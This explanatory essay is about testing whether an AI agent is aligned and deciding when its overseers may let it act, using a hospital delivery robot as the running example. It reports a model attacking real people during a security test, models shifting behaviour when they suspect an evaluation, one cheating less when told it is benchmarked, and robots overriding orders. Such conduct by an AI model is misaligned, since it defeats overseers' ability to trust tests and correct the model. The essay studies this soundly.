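Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can establish exact alignment if three conditions hold. The person must be able to write down her reward function. The robot must be rational, meaning it always picks actions that maximize some reward function of its own. Both reward functions must be weighted sums of the same features, such as minutes taken and patients disturbed, though the weights may differ.

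The tester can then ask for the robot's weights, its scores of particular situations, its estimates of future reward, or which of two courses of action it prefers. By her own values, the best action in each situation ranks above the others, and each of these rankings limits the weights a robot could have and still agree with her. A robot whose weights satisfy every limit is aligned. Many limits are redundant, and a standard calculation removes them. For one small map with a goal, open ground and water, two questions were enough. One checked whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more open ground, and the other checked whether it would rather cross open ground than water.

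The proof fails without the assumption that the robot is rational. Brown and colleagues show that if the robot might follow any rule, nobody can verify exact alignment by watching a finite number of actions. A robot that picks between two options at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten questions. The tester can become fairly confident that the robot isn't choosing at random, but each answer is then only one more trial, so the failure-rate bound for track records applies again.

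They also prove that two tests can be enough for a whole family of environments, including ones with different actions and consequences, as long as the possible situations and the person's reward function stay the same. But the tester must be able to build any environment she likes and see what the robot would do in every situation in it. For the hospital, that would mean building two strange hospitals and learning what the robot would do at every spot in both.

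### Two questions for the delivery robot

An invented example shows how a couple of answers can cover routes that nobody has tested. Suppose the hospital knows that its robot always picks the route with the lowest cost, and that

cost = minutes + L × patients disturbed

The hospital doesn't know L, the number of minutes the robot will spend to avoid disturbing one patient. It asks the robot to choose between a 10-minute route that disturbs nobody and a 6-minute route that disturbs one patient. The robot chooses the 10-minute route, so 10 < 6 + L, and L is more than 4. The hospital then replaces the 6-minute route with a 2-minute route that also disturbs one patient. The robot chooses the 2-minute route, so 2 + L < 10, and L is less than 8.

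The hospital can now predict many other choices. If a faster route saves 4 minutes or less for each extra patient it disturbs, the robot will take the quieter one. If it saves 8 minutes or more per patient, the robot will take the faster one.

| Quieter route | Faster route | Minutes saved per extra patient | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, nobody disturbed | 12 minutes, one disturbed | 3 | Quieter |
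| 20 minutes, nobody disturbed | 14 minutes, two disturbed | 3 | Quieter |
| 30 minutes, one disturbed | 12 minutes, three disturbed | 9 | Faster |
| 11 minutes, nobody disturbed | 5 minutes, one disturbed | 6 | Not settled |

The reason for a delay doesn't affect the robot's choice. If a pipe bursts one night and the only quick way around it saves 9 minutes but wakes a patient, the robot will wake the patient. The supervisor may never have thought about burst pipes, and the robot's route may startle her, but the hospital could have predicted it from the two answers.

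With more questions, the hospital could predict the choice between more routes. A choice in which the faster route saves 6 minutes would show whether L is above or below 6, and each further question could halve the remaining range. After ten of them, the hospital would know L to within a quarter of a second.

Whether the hospital needs those extra questions depends on the building. Suppose the hospital thinks that avoiding one disturbance is worth 5 minutes and the robot's L is 7. Their choices match on both test questions but differ on any route that saves 6 minutes by disturbing one patient. If the building has no such route, the difference never appears. Brown and colleagues' basic tests have the same limitation, because the tester designs each one for a particular environment.

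### A robot with a different rule

All of this depends on the formula for weighing disturbances. Suppose the robot adds 6 minutes for any disturbance, no matter how many patients wake. It would still give the same answers to both questions, since 10 is less than 6 + 6 and 2 + 6 is less than 10. But if a route saves 7 minutes and wakes twelve patients, the robot will take it, because it adds only 6 minutes for all twelve. Under the hospital's formula, it should take the quieter route, because saving 7 minutes is far too little to justify waking twelve patients.

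The formula also has no term for isolation areas, so a robot could pass the test and then cut through an isolation ward whose patients are all asleep behind closed doors. It has no term for asking a frail visitor to hold a fire door either.

Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't help much because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any behavior is rational for an agent that scores every situation zero. The prediction about the burst pipe therefore depends mostly on the assumed form of the cost, and we can't confirm that form from the two answers.

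Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. In its defense, they say that the features can be as complicated as the tester likes, including ones learned by a neural network, and that other researchers have built robots that detect when their features don't explain what a person wants and ask for new input. They add that even imperfect features might give a useful approximate test. This defense is reasonable for a robot with a narrow job. But a tester may not know what a learned feature stands for, and with many more weights to check she generally needs more than two questions. A hospital that bought its route planner from a vendor would do better to ask the vendor for the actual cost formula and use the questions to check it.

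### When the tester gets the answer wrong

Both methods need somebody who knows the right action. Huang and colleagues admit that their approach places a heavy burden on users, who have to know the task well. They think people who supervise cars or factory robots probably do, but people who supervise more complex work may not.

A commentator thought AlphaGo's move 37 in a game of Go was a mistake. A tester who shared that view and saw the move on a list of critical states might have rejected the better player for a wrong action, the type of error that most reduced trust in the Pong program. Such a list could also leave out important positions. KataGo didn't detect the danger to its ring of stones until too late, so its own estimates presumably wouldn't have marked those positions as critical, and no tester would have seen them.

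Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a robot that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense to people. They suspect that such a robot hasn't understood the task and will fail somewhere outside its training. That seems a sensible default as long as the tester is a better judge than the robot, but AlphaGo's move 37 made sense to experts only afterwards.

People also find it hard to state their own values. Brown and colleagues built tests for a simulated car from a series of preferences instead of a written reward function. When a computer with fixed values supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

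### An agent that doesn't act as it answers

The two-question test also assumes that the robot will do in the corridor what it chose in the test. For a route planner this is easy to arrange, because the same software can answer the question and steer the robot. A language model generates both its answer to a question and its next action on a job as text, but in very different circumstances, and nothing guarantees that they will agree. Tests of faithfulness also found that a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it.

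In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation, observed the model's actions, and asked it about the scope of the task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

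A tester who had only asked questions would have correctly concluded that the model could tell which attacks were harmful, but she would have been wrong to infer that it wouldn't carry them out. While working, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. This may explain the mismatch, but it doesn't make the model's answers a better guide to its actions.

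### Agents that suspect a test

Many current models can also often tell when they are being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

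Suppose the delivery robot used L = 6 whenever it suspected a test and L = 1 otherwise. It would pass both of the hospital's questions, but on an ordinary afternoon it would disturb a patient to save 4 minutes, because 6 + 1 is less than 10. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the hospital would only learn more precisely that L is 6 in tests and would learn nothing about the value the robot uses at work.

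A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily act differently, though. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not a model believes it is being tested. An invariant model could recognize every test without making the results less useful. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read its internal activity, 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

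### What the agent thinks the test is about

Researchers at OpenAI have measured such an effect in tests that resemble critical states. The formula doesn't transfer easily to language-model agents, which usually have no learned value for each action and can write almost anything as their next step, but testers can still pick out the important moments themselves. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared its decisions in evaluations with similar decisions in real use.

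All six models in the study did worse in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

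So these tests made the agents look less safe than they were, whereas people usually worry about the opposite. This should give an overseer little reassurance, because if a model's score depends on its guess about a test's purpose, a test with an obvious purpose could make the same model look safer than it is.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a shift in that direction. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the chart covers a single task.

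Fable 5.2's drop doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little. The added line also described the benchmark as a measure of behavior, which is close to stating the purpose of the test, and the models were different.

Any method that concentrates on critical moments may let an agent infer that it is being tested, and for what, because chances to cheat or do serious damage are rare in ordinary work but common in safety tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly. This requires records of how agents handled comparable decisions in real use, and no such records exist for a situation that has not yet come up.

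## When should an overseer let an unexpected action go ahead?

The hospital supervisor may conclude from the robot's record, message and test results that its detour has a 90% chance of going well. To decide whether to stop the robot, she also has to consider how bad a failure would be and what would be lost by stopping it if it was doing the right thing.

### The break-even probability

Zahedi and colleagues treat the decision to rely on a robot as a comparison of expected values. Let p be the probability that the action keeps the contract, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of stopping it. Letting the robot continue is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and stopping it is worth −c. The supervisor should therefore let it continue if

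p > (L − c) / (G + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dose on time is a gain of 10, medicine stuck behind a locked door is a loss of 90, and sending a porter instead is a loss of 5. The threshold is (90 − 5) / (10 + 90), or 85%, so a 90% chance of success is just enough. If the pharmacy keeps a spare dose on the ward, the loss from a failed detour drops to 10 and the threshold falls to (10 − 5) / (10 + 10), or 25%. The supervisor should then allow a detour that she thinks will probably fail, as long as its chance of success is above 25%.

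Stopping the robot can also be risky. If no porter is free and stopping it would cause a loss of 50, the threshold for letting it go ahead is only 40%, assuming the original loss of 90.

### Checking first

The supervisor may also be able to check before she decides. Suppose she can phone a nurse near the service passage and learn for certain whether the detour is sound, and that making the call counts as a loss of 2. She then stops the robot only if the detour is unsound. With p at 90% and the original loss of 90, the three options compare as follows.

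| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 | 0 |
| Stop it | −5 | −5 |
| Check first | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 2 | 6.5 |

With these stakes, checking is the best option when p is between about 13% and 98%. With the spare dose on the ward, it is best only between 13% and 60%, so at 90% she should let the robot go ahead without checking, which is worth 8.

Real checks are less reliable than this. If the nurse misses one bad detour in five, checking is worth 4.8, which is still much better than guessing. But if she only reads a message that the robot sends on every detour, she loses 2 and learns nothing, so checking is worth −2. A check also has to be quick. If the nurse takes ten minutes to answer the phone, the dose will be late whatever she reports.

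### When p is a guess

The supervisor may not have a firm figure for p. For example, she may think the robot's new map is equally likely to be good, giving its detours a 97% chance of success, or poor, giving them a 75% chance. For a single detour, only the average matters. It is 86%, which is just high enough that she should let the robot continue.

The supervisor's uncertainty about the map matters more if the hospital expects a hundred such detours, because the same map will be good or poor for all of them. Letting every detour go ahead is worth −4 per detour on average. If the hospital first found out whether the map was good, it could allow the detours if it was (worth 7 each) and stop them if it wasn't (−5 each), for an average of 1. The information is worth 5 per detour, or 500 in total, so the hospital should be willing to pay for a proper test, even though the supervisor can't run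 one in half a minute.

A short record leaves a wider range of plausible success rates. After six independent detours without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a best guess of 87.5%, which is above the 85% threshold, but the failure-rate bound allows a success rate as low as 61%. Using the best guess seems reasonable when the hospital can tolerate a mistake. Otherwise, the lower figure is easier to defend, because the best guess after six trials depends heavily on what one assumed beforehand.

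When an action is unlike any before it, such as asking a visitor to hold a fire door, the supervisor's estimate of p may be little more than a guess. She then does better to reduce L, for example by telling the robot to wait at the door or sending somebody to walk with it. If L is no larger than the loss from stopping the robot, the threshold is zero or less, and she can let the robot continue without knowing p.

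### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

All this assumes that the robot stops when she presses the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to let her switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off. Its only goal is to do what is best for the human.

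Suppose the delivery robot estimates a 70% chance that the supervisor would value a detour at 10, and a 30% chance that she would value it at −20 because it passes a room where a family is grieving. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the supervisor knows what she wants, she allows the detour in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. Waiting is worth 6 more than acting at once because the robot gets information before it commits itself, as the supervisor did when she phoned the nurse.

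Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, because it has nothing to learn from the human.

Human error weakens this result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is very likely to press the switch for no good reason.

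The more confident the robot is, the less error it should tolerate from the supervisor. In the example above, if she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 46%. But if the robot is 95% sure that she would welcome the detour, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so even a 10% error rate makes waiting the worse option.

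The paper's own model of error is kinder to people, who in it go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(override)

Responsiveness is how much more likely, on average, the human becomes to allow the action as its true value rises. P(override) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second term is what it would lose if she pressed the button at random.

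A robot designed to be very unsure of itself would keep asking about things it could have worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty lowers the robot's value to the human, and lowers it more when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot with little reason to accept correction and one too inefficient to be useful. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

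The argument applies only to robots whose goal is whatever the human wants. The robot that a technician set to avoid crowds has a fixed goal and is certain of it, so it has no reason in the game to wait for the supervisor. Waiting also has no downside in the game, but a robot carrying antibiotics loses time while the supervisor thinks.

### When the overseer can't see the corridor

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but the hospital supervisor can't see the cleaning crew. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that a robot should sometimes act without asking, even when it has the right goal and its overseer is perfectly rational.

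In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
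| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff over the four combinations is then 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking, since the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. The average then rises to 7/4, higher than under any other arrangement.

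The assistant in this example can ask permission but can't tell the user which code it has. If it could, she would run the code only when it matched her computer, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the whole decision without loss. This is a good reason to have the delivery robot send the supervisor its map of the closure along with its request.

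Partial communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a limited message, or a better-informed human, makes it optimal for the AI to defer less often. So giving the supervisor another camera might not give the robot more reason to wait for her.

### Robots that second-guess orders

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action, but overseers also give orders, sometimes ones they don't mean. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes chooses badly. One robot carries out every order, while the other uses her orders to estimate her preferences and then does whatever is best by that estimate.

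Suppose the supervisor has sent the delivery robot by the quieter corridor every night for a month. One night she taps the route past the sleeping patients, which is a minute faster. A robot that simply obeys will wake the patients, while one that infers from the past month that she tapped the wrong route will take the quieter corridor.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot's model of the person is correct and it uses the best possible estimate, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right by the person's own preferences. When the person made more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to reach, because the robot learned less about what the person wanted from careless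 orders.

The advantage can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The delivery robot's formula counts only minutes and disturbed patients. Suppose the supervisor orders it to take 14 minutes going around an isolation ward when it could go through in 9, and neither route would disturb anyone. The longer route scores worse however heavily the formula weights disturbances, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and drives through the ward. An obedient robot would have gone around the ward and kept the contract.

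In the simulations, robots that were missing relevant features disobeyed too often, and some performed worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still performed better than the robot that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

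They also propose a test that lets a robot catch this error. The robot obeys its first orders unconditionally and checks whether any preferences in its model would explain each one. An adequate model should explain nearly every order, so if many orders have no explanation, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, robots whose models were missing features did better than without the test, and robots with an adequate model did no worse once the trial ended. The test would catch the missing isolation ward only if the supervisor happened to send the robot around it during the trial period.

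Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now to err toward obedience, because a robot's model of human preferences is almost certainly wrong somewhere. That seems the right default, because an overseer can't tell a robot that has spotted her mistake from one that has misunderstood her. Both do something she didn't ask for. If the robot does what she tells it, she can at least notice and correct her own mistakes.

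### The guide dog at the curb

Obedience is a poor default when the order is dangerous. A trained guide dog refuses to move if its blind handler tells it to cross the road when a car is coming. Researchers call this "intelligent disobedience", and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI systems need it too. A system would need to know its standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe, and understand the current instruction. It would then infer the plan behind the instruction and check whether that plan conflicts with its goals. If it does, the system can ask a question, propose another plan or, if necessary, override the command.

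A system that infers the plan can object early. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely make the next turn, but the route leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage. The robot suggests another route before turning instead of waiting to refuse at the curb.

People seem to approve of such refusals when they can see the danger. *The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark* (2025) reports a study in which participants read short stories about a robot given an unsafe command. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust in the robot was 2.84 if it complied, 6.11 if it refused out of concern about harm, and 6.20 if it refused and offered a safer alternative. But the stories made clear that the commands were unsafe, whereas players in the firefighting game couldn't see why their robot teammate didn't come. They trusted it far less at first, even when it gave a good reason.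 Most real overseers are closer to the players' position, because a refusal is most useful when the machine has detected something they haven't.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the guide dog mathematically in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. At each step a leader proposes a move, and a follower either obeys or blocks it. The leader can recognize a move that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful moves from harmless ones. The leader scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful move and −1 for blocking any other.

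The best strategy for the follower is to block harmful moves and obey the rest. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the pair will then reach the goal if a safe path to it exists, even though the leader never has the final say. If there is no safe path, the pair is in what they call a "safety trap". No available move reaches the goal, and every harmless move leads to another position where the same is true. For example, a handler might be on a traffic island with fast roads on all sides. She can walk up and down safely, but the dog rightly refuses every attempt to leave.

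A follower can be right every time it refuses and still leave the handler stranded. The scoring makes this worse because the follower earns a point for each harmful move it blocks, so it scores highest in a trap, where it can keep blocking forever. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can avoid traps by always proposing moves toward the goal, but their proof assumes that the follower never misjudges a danger and that the surroundings don't change. In practice, surroundings can change, so a guide dog can wait for a gap in the traffic. A robot may also mistake a harmless move for a harmful one and create a trap where none existed. The hospital would need a rule for this, such as having the robot call a person after two refusals.

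### Refusing and taking over

Mirsky discusses objections to building machines that can disobey. One is that nobody may be clearly accountable. For example, a patient might miss a dose because a robot refused a supervisor's correct instruction in a situation its engineers never considered. Another is misuse. People already get around language models' protections by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and an ability to disobey could give them a new way to persuade a system to ignore its safeguards.

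Both objections apply more strongly when a machine takes an action nobody requested than when it refuses an order, because a refusal leaves things mostly as they were and hands the decision back to a person. If a prankster convinces the delivery robot that the corridor is unsafe, it stops, and the hospital bears the cost c of sending a porter. If he convinces it that a fire justifies leaving its permitted area, it may take the medicine anywhere, and the hospital risks L. A refusal also preserves accountability, since the supervisor can find another way to deliver the dose and answer for that choice. After an unrequested action, she may not find out about the decision until it is too late to change it.

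Mirsky's scale of disobedience includes both kinds. A guide dog that won't cross is refusing, while one that pulls its handler around an obstacle has briefly taken control. At a higher level, a warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. The scale doesn't always put the mildest behavior lowest. Its example for the lowest level at which a system can disobey is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. This action is small, but unlike the guide dog's refusal to cross, it reverses a decision the user has just made.

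The warehouse robot would be right to move the explosives if there really were a fire. But a general permission to exceed limits in an emergency is only as safe as the machine's judgment of what counts as an emergency. The Claude models that attacked real organizations during security exercises had also found reasons to dismiss the evidence that they should stop. Mirsky would begin with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined limits, and leave ultimate control with human designers.

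A hospital could reasonably let its robot refuse an order it judges unsafe, if the robot reports the refusal at once and gives a reason somebody can check. The hospital should permit takeovers only in emergencies it has specified in advance, as the Air Force did with its collision avoidance system. It should treat a refusal to stop as a takeover, because the robot keeps acting against the wishes of the person responsible for it.

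Refusal can also be dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane of a freeway or a surgical robot halts halfway through a stitch. In such cases c may be larger than L, and the machine should either refuse before it starts or continue to the next safe stopping point.

### What twenty students wanted to approve

An overseer can't make these judgments for every action, but she can sort actions into types and decide in advance which types an agent may take without asking. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines where people draw that line. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

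| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in some files | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but the students trusted the agent with it almost as much as with their schedules. They could look at the file themselves before submitting it. The email was different because it had already gone to someone else when they saw it. All 20 complained that the agent had sent it without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret over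 what an agent did without approval, even if it did it well.

In terms of the threshold, the students were responding sensibly to L. A bad recommendation does little harm if you can ignore it, but a bad email to a professor can't be taken back. The students also disliked smaller surprises. Eight were taken aback when the agent saved their schedule as a file without telling them, though the schedule was useful.

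The email task also had the lowest success rating, so students may have trusted the agent less on it partly because the emails were worse. All the students did the tasks in the same order, used a single agent that sends messages without a preview, and knew the email was going to a test account. As the researchers acknowledge, the email task differed from the assignment check in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of being visible to others.

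### Permission that can grow and shrink

Several recent proposals turn this kind of sorting into a system of permissions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, with a person approving it where appropriate. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar working system for scientific computing. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else or submit a job.

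The threshold shows why each type of action needs its own standard of evidence. Suppose the gain is still 10 and the loss from stopping is still 5, and the hospital requires the failure-rate bound to be below the threshold before the robot may act without asking.

| Type of action | Loss if it fails | Threshold | Independent successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour with a spare dose on the ward | 10 | 25% | 3 |
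| Detour with the only dose | 90 | 85% | 19 |
| Asking a visitor to hold a fire door | 990 | 98.5% | 199 |

An agent's past successes justify trust only if they are of the right type. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent therefore earns autonomy separately for each skill.

The evidence also has to come from comparable conditions. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, point out that the same code needs different evidence depending on whether a developer will review it or the agent will add it directly to the product. Without a review, nobody may notice a subtle error until it causes a failure. *PegasusAI Studio* requires evidence that an agent can carry out an action reliably without human correction before the action can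 run unattended. A log of approvals from users who accept almost everything, like the one from Anthropic's coding agent, would not be enough.

Permission should be easier to lose than to gain. In *The Digital Apprentice*, promotion requires both evidence and a person's recorded decision, while demotion happens automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for coding agents, which are demoted automatically if, for example, a model upgrade makes results worse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also treats authority as reversible and requires current evidence to keep justifying it. This asymmetry makes sense when L is much larger than c. A hospital that withdraws permission from a good robot pays for some unnecessary porters, but leaving permission with a bad robot may lose a patient's only dose.

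The hospital should demote the robot when it breaches the contract, whether or not the breach was expected and whatever the outcome. If the hospital demotes the robot whenever it does something surprising, it will punish the 11-minute detour around the cleaning crew and end up with a robot that waits in blocked corridors. Judging the robot only by whether the medicine arrived on time would reward the 9-minute trip through the isolation ward.

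The hospital then has to decide how much permission to withdraw. If robot A entered the isolation ward because its map didn't mark the ward as off limits, every robot with that map should lose permission to choose its own detours, even those with perfect records. They can still carry medicine down the main corridor. A robot that loses permission mid-trip still needs somewhere safe to stop.

An organization can also refuse permission to an agent that has earned it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organization is willing to assume, and predicts that most applications will stay at the lower three of its five levels. At the third level, agents carry out actions themselves, but people supervise them and can interrupt and reverse their actions. A hospital might be convinced that its robot handles visitors well and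 still decide that only staff should ask visitors for help.

Some actions won't fit any category on the hospital's list, such as when the robot first asks a visitor to hold a door. The safest default is for the robot to ask permission before doing anything that isn't on the list, but it has to recognize that the action is new. If its software classifies the request as "opening a door", which it has done a thousand times, it will go ahead without asking permission.
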